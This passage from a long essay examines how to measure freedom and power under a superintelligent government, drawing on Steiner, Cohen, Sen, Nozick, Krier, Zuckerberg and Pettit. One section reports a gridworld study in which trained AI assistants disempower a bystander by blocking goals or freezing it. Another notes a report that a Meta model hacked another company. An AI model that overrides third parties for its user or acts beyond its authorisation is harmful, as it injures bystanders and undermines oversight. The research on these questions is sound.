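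They also warn that the robot might gain power faster than the people it serves. They imagine a row of boxes full of switches, where each switch controls one feature of the world. A human can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in every box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot opens each box in turn and gives the person the switches she can use. It keeps the others because handing them over would take time and do nothing for her.

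If every box holds ten switches and she can read four of the labels in each, she has 20 switches after five boxes and the robot has 30. The robot does not aim to use its switches, but it will flip the leftover ones if the next box appears only after it does. Heitzig and Potham suggest that scientific research could work the same way if a robot told people everything it discovered but only the robot could understand some of the findings.

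They think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power is rising too. Their measure cannot settle the question, because it records only what people can do. After each box, the woman with the switches has more power than before, but the robot's lead over her has grown by two switches.

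## Can everyone's choices grow at the same time?

Hillel Steiner, who measured liberty by the share of a person's actions that others don't prevent, thought that a society can move freedom from one person to another but can't create more of it unless it finds more space or more physical things. For example, a robot that gives one person a key may have to take it from someone else.

### Steiner's conservation argument

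Every action needs physical things. To plough a field, a farmer needs the field, a plough and her own body. The blog post *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) lays out Steiner's reasoning. Someone is free to act only if she possesses the things the action needs, or would possess them if she chose to act. Otherwise, other people have those things. One person's freedom to plough the field therefore implies that others are unfree to use it.

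Schmidt calls the result the Zero Sum Thesis, which holds that the total amount of freedom stays the same as long as the range of space and material objects does. Steiner therefore saw no point in trying to maximize the total, since a government could only change how much of it each person has.

On this view, the abolition of slavery moved control over enslaved people's bodies from the owners to the people themselves, without changing the total amount of control. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* agrees that the owners lost freedom, and rightly, because the law began to stop them from beating people and forcing them to work. But it argues that nobody knows how to subtract that loss from the gain, because there is no agreed unit of freedom. It cites the philosopher Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania, which had few traffic lights but no free elections or freedom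 of religion. If we counted prevented actions, Albania might seem freer, because Londoners stop at red lights far more often than they vote. If abolition left the total unchanged, the total is a poor measure of what abolition achieved.

### More things, and things many people can use

Steiner's thesis assumes a fixed stock of things, and a superintelligent government might enlarge the stock. Suppose the invented town of 1,000 adults has 10,000 useful things, each with one owner, so the average adult commands ten. The regime then raises the number to a million, and the average adult commands 1,000. Everyone can now command more things than before, but the average adult has gained nothing by Steiner's ratio, because they still command a thousandth of what exists while other people control the rest. The amount matters more than the share to someone who wants to build a house.

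Some goods don't fit the argument even if the stock is fixed, because one person's use doesn't stop anyone else's. A thousand people can cook from the same recipe on the same evening, though each needs a kitchen. Technology can also make existing things more useful, so a field that once fed one family can feed ten.

Schmidt gives two simpler counterexamples. If one man breaks another's legs, the victim can do much less and nobody can do correspondingly more, so the total falls. Better sanitation raises the total, because healthier people can do more without taking anything from others.

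A defender of Steiner could answer the second example with Berlin's distinction between being unfree and being unable. Huseynli defends a similar distinction in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, where workers who block a road make a driver unfree to continue, but a landslide doesn't. By this definition, a machine that cleared every landslide would make nobody freer. That may save Steiner's claim that freedom is conserved, but it doesn't limit how many options people can have, since the machine would still let drivers get home.

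The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester rejects Steiner's starting point. In *A Critique of “A Critique of Lester's Account of Liberty”*, he argues that liberty can't mean freedom of action, because people would then have to compete for it. He defines it as the absence of new constraints that people impose on what others want. Everyone can gain liberty in this sense, for example if everyone stops stealing. But wants can still conflict. Suppose a man lights a fire to keep warm, and the smoke drifts into his neighbour's house. Whether the fire is put out or left burning, one of them is constrained. Lester would look for the compromise or compensation that keeps the total constraint lowest. A government that gave the man a smokeless heater would remove the conflict.

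### Ten places to stand

In a reply that Schmidt quotes at length, Ian Carter shows that people can gain freedom even without new things. He imagines an empty room divided into ten units, each just big enough for one person. If two people split the room evenly, each can stand in five units. If they share it, each can stand in any of the nine units the other person isn't in, so their combined total rises from ten to eighteen.

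The mistake in the conservation argument is to infer that if one person possesses a unit, no one else does. Steiner allows a second kind of possession, which depends on what someone would choose. Two people can have this kind of possession over the same empty unit at the same time, because either would possess it if she stepped into it.

Carter's arithmetic also works for larger groups, where it shows a limit.

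| People in the room | Units open to each if they divide it | Units open to each if they share it | Total if they share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With ten people, nobody can move and sharing doesn't help. Sharing helps most when there is space to spare, which is one reason a richer society could have less conflict over space. Sharing also suits some uses better than others. A painter who wants to leave a half-finished canvas overnight needs a unit nobody else will enter.

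### The locked room

The total of 18 includes choices that people can't all make at once. If eight people share the room, each can move into either of the two empty units, but if all eight try, at most two will succeed. In 1979, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a more extreme case.

Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one door and a single key. Any of them could pick up the key, open the door and leave, but the door would let only one person out before closing for good. None of the ten is going to try, so any one of them would succeed if she tried, and each is therefore free to leave. Adding up their individual freedoms gives ten freedoms to leave, the same total as if the door stayed open for everybody. Cohen concluded that the ten are collectively unfree in a way that this total leaves out.

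The table uses bits to show the difference between Cohen's door, a door that stays open, and a door so heavy that all ten people must push through it together.

| The door | Bits each person has | Sum of individual bits | Outcomes the ten can bring about together | Bits they have together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts after one person leaves | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Stays open | 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
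| Opens only if all ten push | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Cohen's door allows only 11 outcomes, because either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does. With the open door, each person can stay or go whatever the others do, so there are 1,024 possible outcomes. The individual totals are equal because each person's bit in the first room is counted on the condition that the other nine don't use theirs.

Matthew Kramer tried to defend measuring a group's freedom as the sum of its members' freedom by changing what the sum counts. With the door open, any of the ten people could leave without trapping the others, but in Cohen's locked room nobody can. If leaving without harming anyone is a combination of actions important enough to count for a lot, each person in the locked room has less freedom, and so does the group. Schmidt accepts this answer. He also suspects that people misjudge the case because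 they can't really imagine ten prisoners who have no intention of leaving, and picture a rush for the key instead.

Another fix is to stop assuming the others will hold back. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals other people might have when they estimate how likely a person is to attain a goal. Suppose each of the other nine wants to leave half the time, and everyone who wants the key is equally likely to reach it first. A prisoner who wants to leave then succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. By their measure of individual power, with the exponent set at 2 and no loss from waiting, she has about 0.06 bits instead of 1. The total for all ten is 0.6 bits, compared with 10 for the open door.

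This distinguishes the two rooms, but 0.6 bits is much less than the 3.5 bits that the ten have if they cooperate. They could draw lots, for example, or agree to send out the person who most needs a doctor. Adding up what each person can do separately always leaves out those possibilities.

### What a group can do only together

In a town, these differences appear whenever people want the same thing. Each of 1,000 adults may be able to book the only hall for a wedding on Saturday, but the hall has room for just one wedding. If building a second hall takes everyone's labour, only the town as a whole has that option. A government could truthfully report that every adult was able to marry in the hall on Saturday, even though 998 would be turned away if they all tried.

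The third door in the table belongs with the second hall. Schmidt describes a similar case from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, in which a group can carry a piano upstairs, but each member can hold up her corner only if the others hold up theirs. Schmidt concludes that a group is free to do anything it would succeed in doing if it tried, regardless of what its members could do separately.

Cohen used the locked room to explain how workers could be unfree under capitalism. Any one of them may be able to leave the working class, but they can't all leave while capitalism lasts. Carter replied that individual freedom explains most of this, because leaving the working class is very hard for each worker and few are likely to succeed. He added that, by the Marxists' own account, workers have a large freedom as a group, because they could end capitalism if they acted together.

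Even so, Schmidt leaves group freedoms out of a society's total. If the total included everything that any imaginable group could do, it would be absurdly large. Everyone called Schmidt, Schmitt or Smith could do a great deal together, but this makes no individual Schmidt freer. If the total included only what groups are likely to do when a member wants to take part, those options would already be among each member's own. Schmidt also thinks that freedom matters only because of what it does for individuals.

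His second point works when one more willing person is enough, but it works less well for the heavy door. If each prisoner doubts that the other nine will push, leaving isn't on anyone's list, though a short conversation might add it to everyone's. People who never talk to each other would get the same score as people who physically couldn't move the door. Most political control also depends on people acting together. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could calculate every group's power to attain shared goals and build the total from that, but their own formula uses only individuals.

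### Goods that depend on rank

Some options, such as owning the longest yacht in the world, can't be available to everyone at once. Economists call a good "positional" if its value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's.

Positional goods can make one person's gain another's loss even when everyone has more. Suppose ten houses in a town overlook the sea and go to the ten highest bidders. A woman who lives in one has to bid again when her lease ends. By then her wealth has doubled but everyone else's has tripled, so she loses the house. She can now afford many things she couldn't before, but not the home she had. Her share of the town's wealth matters more for getting a sea view than how much wealth she has, so Steiner's ratio describes her position better than a count of what she can buy.

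A superintelligent government could create more of some positional goods. It might build an artificial coast with room for 1,000 houses, or organize 1,000 different races so that every adult could win one. The coast would satisfy people who like looking at the sea, but not people who want a view their neighbours lack. If every adult had a medal, medals would probably impress people less.

### A total that favours people with less

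Even if a government could add up everyone's choices correctly, it might be wrong to aim for the largest sum. Schmidt gives two reasons. The first is that extra freedom usually does more good for someone who has little of it than for someone who has a lot. The second is fairness, which he explains with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone has to go on a mission that will probably kill them. One candidate is slightly better at the job, so sending her would produce the most benefit. But it seems unfair to give her no chance of staying at home when the others have as much reason to go.

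A government could instead promise everyone enough freedom and count how many people reach that level. Schmidt shows that this count can favour a society where most people have far less freedom. Suppose that enough means 10 units. A society where one person has 10 units and three others have 1 each would rank above a society where all four have 9, because nobody in the second society has enough.

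Heitzig and Potham's formula has no such threshold. It adds up what people lack:

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))

I is a person's individual power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power. With ξ = 1, someone with no bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with one bit ½, and someone with three bits ⅛. The logarithm converts the sum back into bits, and the minus sign makes higher scores better.

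Several axioms lead to this form. The total depends only on how much power individuals have, not who they are. It rises when anyone gains power while nobody loses any. It also rises when power moves from someone with more to someone with less, as long as their positions don't reverse. Adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the total, so the most powerful people add almost nothing to it. Two further axioms, about delays and combining independent situations, produce the exponential and the logarithm.

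| Bits held by two people | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 and 3 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 1.0 |

If two people start with three bits each, and one rises to ten while the other falls to one, the sum nearly doubles but P halves. With ξ = 1, P cannot exceed the weaker person's number of bits. From the same starting point, giving one person seven extra bits therefore raises P by only about as much as giving each person one. Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot with this objective would usually divide resources equally between two people, unless power rose very steeply with resources.

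They also proved a result about a person's last bit of choice. Suppose that several people have one bit each, and one of them loses hers and is left with a single option. No gain to k other people can make up for this if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, k is 1, so the result protects her against a gain to one other person but not against gains to two. If two others each rise from one bit to more than two, P goes up even though she has lost her last choice. To protect one adult in a town of 1,000 against any gains to the other 999, ξ would have to be about 10, and in a world of eight billion people, about 33.

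A low value of ξ can therefore permit a severe loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 adults has four bits today, and the new regime gives 999 of them ten bits and leaves the last with none. With ξ = 1, P rises from about −6 to about −1.

A high value of ξ has the opposite fault, the usual objection to this kind of formula. With ξ = 10, raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 bits would outweigh cutting 500 others from ten bits to two, or from 1,024 options to four. Few people would accept that exchange on behalf of the 500. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that every individual has some minimal rights. Yet for any fixed ξ, this protection stops applying once enough others would benefit from breaking it, and people don't usually think rights work that way. A government that wanted to guarantee everyone at least one bit could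 forbid itself to take that bit away and use the formula for everything else.

### An assistant that serves one user

A more immediate danger is that a machine will consider only its owner's choices. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, and whenever one of them reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Walls and boxes stood in the way. The assistant could move boxes, and its training rewarded it only for helping the user.

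The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions over three steps affected the resulting state. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

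| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: empowering assistant | Bystander disempowered: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants took power away from the bystander in different ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square itself. Another arranged the boxes to leave one narrow gap and stood in it. The most powerful goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because it already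 assumed that the bystander would move at random.

The 96 per cent figure is hard to dismiss, but the figures near 50 per cent are weaker evidence. The paper counts any drop in influence, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered the bystander's influence equally often would also score about 50 per cent. The scores also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but with no assistant at all, the bystander would have stayed trapped. Lester's definition of liberty separates imposing a constraint from failing to help, so freezing the bystander would count as a loss of liberty and leaving the box alone would not.

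A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. When the empowering assistant gained the ability to move any box, the rate of disempowerment fell from 56 to 31 per cent, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone. The goal-inferring assistant showed no significant improvement. The choice of objective made a large difference with the two stronger sets of abilities and no significant difference with the two weaker ones. If the same holds outside a grid, whose choices an AI counts will matter more for a superintelligence than for today's software.

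The researchers also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 106 layouts in which the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

An equal sum is only one way to weight two people. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whichever person had less power, but their simulation had only one person to empower. In a crowd, an assistant would also need to know what each bystander could do, which may be unrealistic when it is meeting most of them for the first time.

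## What rules would people with vast options need?

An assistant that gave weight to everyone's choices would still have to refuse some requests. Most options mainly affect the person who takes them, but a few let one person destroy or take over the options of many others. A superintelligent regime could give ordinary people these dangerous options, so it would need rules against them even if its only aim was to give people as much choice as possible.

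### Four options that need limits

Mass killing is the clearest case. If each of eight billion people could release a lethal pathogen, and only one in a billion did so in any given year, there would be eight releases a year. A ban takes one option from everyone and protects all the options of the people who would otherwise die. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, notes in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) that the capabilities scientists use to design drugs could help someone else design harmful compounds. A strict ban on these capabilities would therefore also remove options from researchers who mean no harm.

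A person who could create a mind with aims of its own might want to own it. A rule against owning such minds would protect the new mind's options by taking away the maker's option to own it, much as abolition took away the option to own slaves. If the machine has no aims or feelings that matter, the rule restricts the maker without protecting anyone. Banning ownership would not be enough, because in the town of 1,000 adults, someone who made 1,001 free minds that shared her opinions could win every vote. Limiting how many minds one person may create would protect existing people's votes and resources, but it would also remove options from anyone who wants to create more.

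Whoever starts claiming resources first has an advantage. Suppose two people send out machines that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves, doubling in number every month. If one person starts a month before the other, her machines will hold two-thirds of the asteroids once all are claimed. With a ten-month lead, they will hold 99.9 per cent. A cap on claims protects latecomers, including people not yet born, but limits the options of those who start early.

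People already bind their later selves, often for good reasons. A borrower can get a loan because she can't cancel the debt next year. But the law usually limits such promises. Courts in many countries will make someone who breaks an employment contract pay compensation, but won't force him to do the work. If people could edit their own minds, a man of 20 could make himself unable ever to leave his job or his religion, and no court could release him. A rule that such changes must be reversible would protect his options at 40, but it would also prevent him at 20 from making a promise nobody could doubt.

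### Sen's liberal paradox

A regime might make two further promises: to let people decide their own private affairs, and to do whatever everybody prefers. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no system can always keep both. He considered three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the system has to work whatever people happen to prefer.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
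- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether they sleep on their back or their side.

Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather Prude had to.

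| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conditions rank the outcomes in a circle:

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He wants to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
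3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Whatever a government does, it breaks one of the conditions. If it destroys the book, it overrules Lewd about his own reading. If it gives the book to Lewd, both men would have preferred that Prude read it. If it makes Prude read the book, it overrules Prude about his own reading.

The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about what others do with their own lives. Such preferences are common, and a superintelligent government would be much better than a human one at detecting them. If it carried out every unanimous preference it found, it would sometimes have to dictate what people read. Sen thought that someone with liberal values might have to give up the Pareto principle, and that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect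 each other's personal choices.

The philosopher Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should not be part of society's ranking of outcomes. People first exercise their rights, and society then chooses only among the outcomes that remain. Lewd therefore reads the book and Prude doesn't, regardless of what each thinks about the other's reading. Ungureanu argues that this solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights.

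### Rights that people can trade

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these "alienable" rights. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his right to read it, which Prude thinks is the worst outcome. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book himself. That removes the first step of the circle and leaves "Prude reads it" ranked first.

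In Gibbard's formal version, preferences alone determine whether someone has waived a right, so Prude doesn't have to agree to anything. A government that knew everyone's preferences could tell him that he had waived his right and hand him the book. Berlin would object that Prude had not chosen anything, so a safer version would count the right as waived only if he agreed.

An agreement also needs enforcement. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather throw it away than read it, and Lewd can't tell whether Prude has kept his promise unless somebody watches him read. A machine could watch him cheaply, but Prude would have to accept surveillance in the part of his life that the right was supposed to protect. Prude can avoid the problem by reading the book before Lewd gets the chance, because then he needs no contract.

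Acting first does not always work. In another of Gibbard's examples, two neighbours who hate each other each want to paint their own house a favourite colour, but care more about making the other live in an ugly house. If both choose freely, both get nice houses, though both would rather that both houses were ugly. If one neighbour goes first and paints their own house an ugly colour, the other has no reason to follow. They need a contract, and someone to stop them from repainting. Both prefer the result, but it would be odd to say that it improves their lives. This is a reason to doubt that a government should always help people get what they all want.

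### Who would make the rules

Four proposals for a society of very free people differ in who makes the rules. The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* proposes a framework of voluntary communities under a minimal state. Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014) develops a similar idea, with a central government that guarantees everyone's right to leave. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) suggests that AI agents could settle many conflicts by bargaining on people's behalf. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) announces Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone a superintelligence of their own.

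| Design | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | What exit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Each community, within limits set by individual rights | The community, under a minimal state | The move itself and any debts |
| Archipelago | Each community, with a few central rules | A central government with the only army | Travel is free, but a leaver may owe extra tax |
| Bargaining through agents | The people affected, starting from rights set by law | Courts and automatic payments | Little to change agents, much more to leave a neighbourhood |
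| Personal superintelligence | Each person, within the law and the provider's safety limits | Police, AI companies and other people's agents | Anyone without an agent has to deal with people who have one |

All four keep some central authority, because no community or contract can protect people from someone who is able to kill them all.

### Communities that people can leave

Nozick began with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, but the inhabitants can leave for worlds that they imagine themselves. If someone creates a world in which he is king and the others are his servants, the servants will leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Real communities could work the same way. Because people who disliked the rules could leave, one community could ban alcohol and another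 could share all property, even though the minimal state could impose neither rule on everybody.

Alexander imagined a wizard who discovers a group of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. The central government, UniGov, forbids war between the islands and stops communities from harming others with pollution or broadcasting to those that don't want to hear. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them. Communities may refuse newcomers, but the capital accepts everyone.

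Being able to leave a community does little for people who were raised to want nothing else. Alexander gives the example of a girl who grows up in a conservative Christian community and turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She may not know that she can leave, or she may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore has strict laws on raising children and requires every child to take a class about the other islands and how to reach them.

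The class gives the girl an option she might never have noticed, but takes away her parents' option of raising her in ignorance of it. Some communities might not survive losing that option. The class also makes UniGov less neutral than it first appears, because someone has to decide what counts as a fair account of the world. Nozick saw a similar difficulty. He thought children should somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognized that their parents might object.

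One class may not do much against a whole childhood, especially if a community has superintelligent tutors who know exactly how to make each child content. The girl might learn about the other islands and feel only pity for the people on them. A defender of exit could rightly reply that every upbringing, including a liberal one, shapes what people want, so her wanting to stay doesn't show that anyone has wronged her. But some methods of shaping a child are worse than others. A rule against editing children's minds or lying to them about the outside world would let parents pass on a religion without making it impossible to abandon. It would protect the child's later self, as the rule about the man of 20 protects his, and with more justification, because the child, unlike him, didn't choose the restrictions.

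Adults who know about their alternatives often stay where they are too. Alexander points out that Americans can move fairly easily to Canada or between fifty states with different laws, yet very few do so for political reasons. Their homes, jobs, friends and families keep them in place. A superintelligent government could give a woman a new house and teach her the local language overnight, but it couldn't make her parents move with her.

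Alexander also hopes that exit will protect people who stay. If workers can leave an oppressive factory town, its owners may have to treat the rest better to keep them. Nozick's thought experiment relies on a similar pressure, because communities compete for members by offering them a share of what their presence is worth. This pressure exists only if communities need people. If machines do all the work, the owners lose nothing when workers leave and have no reason to treat the rest better, so exit helps only those who leave.

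Exit also requires somewhere to go. Alexander admits that the real world lacks his empty islands. Superintelligence might create room in space or under the sea, but newcomers could use it only if the first arrivals had not claimed it all. A cap on claims would therefore protect the right to found new communities as well as latecomers' share of resources.

### Bargaining through AI agents

Neighbours who dislike each other's noise may be able to make a deal instead of moving apart. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal costs too much, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost.

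In one of his examples, a diesel lorry's route runs down a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent asks a high price for entry, and the lorry's agent either pays the family and their neighbours or takes another route. If a woman in labour needs the same road, everyone's agents can drop the price to zero. Unlike a ban on lorries, the agents can distinguish between journeys.

Even with free bargaining, the result can depend on who has which rights at the start. Suppose delivery drones want to fly past a poor woman's window at night. She wouldn't give up her quiet for less than $50 a week, but she can afford to pay only $5 to keep it. The route is worth $20 to the company. If she has a right to quiet, the company won't pay the $50 she wants, and the drones go elsewhere. If the company has a right to fly, she can't pay the $20 it would want, and the drones fly. Krier accepts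 this, and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. He says the starting rights are a constitutional choice, which democratic politics should make.

Krier has several replies to the worry about wealth. Governments could give everyone a voucher for a good agent, or a basic allowance of computing power. Agents could also organize people who are now too scattered to bargain. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately agree on a single price for all of them. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

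A voucher gives the woman by the window a better negotiator, but no more money to negotiate with. Money also decides the beach example. If 5,000 people would each accept $100, the billionaire can close the beach for $500,000, which he may hardly notice. Krier's strongest reply is that some matters should go to a vote in which rich and poor count equally. Somebody then has to decide which matters those are. Krier includes the character of a neighbourhood, but he also describes a developer who buys residents' consent to an ugly building. The residents can't use bargaining to decide whether the matter should be open to bargaining, because the richest would have the most influence over that decision too.

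Some people might also hold out for an enormous payment. Krier suggests that homeowners privately state the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these prices into one offer to the developer that pays everyone the same amount. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating. But if every owner has to agree, the payment must be at least the highest price anyone states, so the owner who states it can raise the payment by asking for more, at the risk of losing the deal. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they state. This would discourage bluffing, but it would heavily tax a widow who honestly says she wouldn't sell her home for ten million dollars.

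There is little evidence yet of how well agents would bargain at this scale. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and obscure prices, and they leave the net effect on welfare open. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents would help an event's attendees meet each other and negotiate community decisions. Because the attendees chose to be there, they probably have less to disagree about than a factory and its neighbours.

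Under Krier's proposal, bargaining between agents would replace many of a government's detailed rules, but not the rules about the most dangerous options. He writes that no one can put a price on a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to make a devastating pathogen, and that the state must forbid it. He also wants courts to enforce the agents' contracts.

### A superintelligence for each person

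Zuckerberg's main argument is that power is safest when many people have it. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win cases he ought to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are today, because rich people could no longer outmatch poor ones. He says the same about cybersecurity, where widely available systems could fix weaknesses before attackers used them.

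The plan would also avoid having to decide what is good for everybody. Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', whereas a personal agent could follow its user's values. But users would not have equal power, because Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power. In a court case, for example, the person who can afford more computing power may still have the better lawyer.

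Power could also become concentrated if an AI learned to improve itself. Zuckerberg considers a system that gets 100 times as much intelligence from the same energy. If it had 1 per cent of the world's computing power and nobody else had the improvement, it would have slightly more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He therefore wants companies to devote most of their computing power to individual people's goals. A company that did this would risk falling behind one that didn't, so the plan depends on enough companies committing to it and keeping that commitment.

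Zuckerberg's argument from balance works better for lawyers than for weapons. One superintelligent lawyer can answer another in court, but a person who has a deadly pathogen isn't stopped by a neighbour who has one too. The neighbour needs a vaccine in time. Balance between users also doesn't protect anyone from an AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

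Zuckerberg answers that defenders should always have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. He would also control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases began to appear, he would adjust the strategy. That is reasonable for threats that start small, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone could adjust the strategy.

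Widely held power may therefore require extensive surveillance. Suppose that eight people a year try to release a pathogen. If the authorities stop 99 per cent of them, one succeeds every 12 or 13 years on average, compared with one every 125 years if they stop 99.9 per cent. To stop that many, they would need to notice almost every attempt, including those by people who had never drawn attention to themselves.

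Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. He also wants everyone to have a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what they ask, which would leave Meta unable to report misuse in that mode. A private agent can still refuse to help with a crime, but Meta also plans to release some models as open source, and a skilled user can remove the refusals from a model that runs on their own computer.

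Controls on laboratory equipment and materials would not require monitoring private conversations, and they may be enough as long as making pathogens requires rare supplies. If superintelligence finds ways to make pathogens from common supplies, inspectors would have to watch kitchens and garages as well. A machine could do the inspecting and show a human what it recorded only if it found a weapon. People would then have privacy from their neighbours and the police but not from the machine, and they would depend on it to report nothing else.

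## Are people free if the system could withdraw or steer their choices?

When a machine inspects people's homes, their privacy depends on its restraint. Everything else a superintelligent sovereign provides also depends on the sovereign's restraint. In the invented town, each of the 1,000 adults can choose from 1,024 life plans under the new regime, but the regime could take away most of those plans tomorrow and nobody could stop it. Philosophers disagree about whether those adults are free if the regime never does this. The regime could also leave every plan in place and influence which ones people choose.

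### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a slave is unfree however much her master lets her do. He takes the idea from Roman thinkers, who understood freedom as legally secure independence from any master. Philosophers call the modern version republican freedom.

Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. By his 1997 definition, quoted in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge their interests. A kindly master therefore dominates his slave even if he never interferes. A tax interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge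 it and the government has to respond.

The town's sovereign fits the definition, because it can interfere with any plan and no vote, court or protest can make it stop. Sparrow draws the same conclusion about a superintelligence that sincerely cares about people. He compares those people to a kind owner's pets, which can roam the house only while the owner allows it. In his view, a government that consults its citizens still dominates them unless they can check it when it fails to convince them, and the ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it. By this reasoning, an administrator that the town could dismiss might offer the same 1,024 plans without dominating anyone.

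Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. He expects people to try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats please their owners, and to find it harder to plan their lives because they must guess how it will react. Those harms depend on what people fear it might do, so they might be slight in a town where everyone trusted the regime completely.

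### Does only the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who measure freedom by what other people prevent, think they can explain the slave's position without the idea of domination. They count her future options as well as her present ones, and give an option less weight if someone is likely to block it. A slave is less free than a citizen because masters are more likely to interfere. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that a correct estimate of this probability remains correct even if the master never interferes. A slave whose master dies without interfering was lucky, but she was still less free than a citizen.

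As Carter and Shnayderman stress, this view already counts interference that would occur only if someone tried to act. If guards would stop a woman from leaving town, she is unfree to leave even if she never tries. Carter also counts the combinations of actions open to a person, so someone who needs her master's favour to travel is less free because she can't both insult him and travel.

The explanation relies on the fact that people with arbitrary power over others tend to use it. A superintelligent sovereign might be an exception. Suppose three governments each offer 1,024 plans but might one day cut the number to 16.

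| Government | Chance of a cut in any year | Chance of a cut within 60 years | Can people contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human ruler nobody can remove | 5% | 95% | No |
| An elected council | 1% | 45% | Yes |
| A superintelligent sovereign | One in a million | 0.006% | No |

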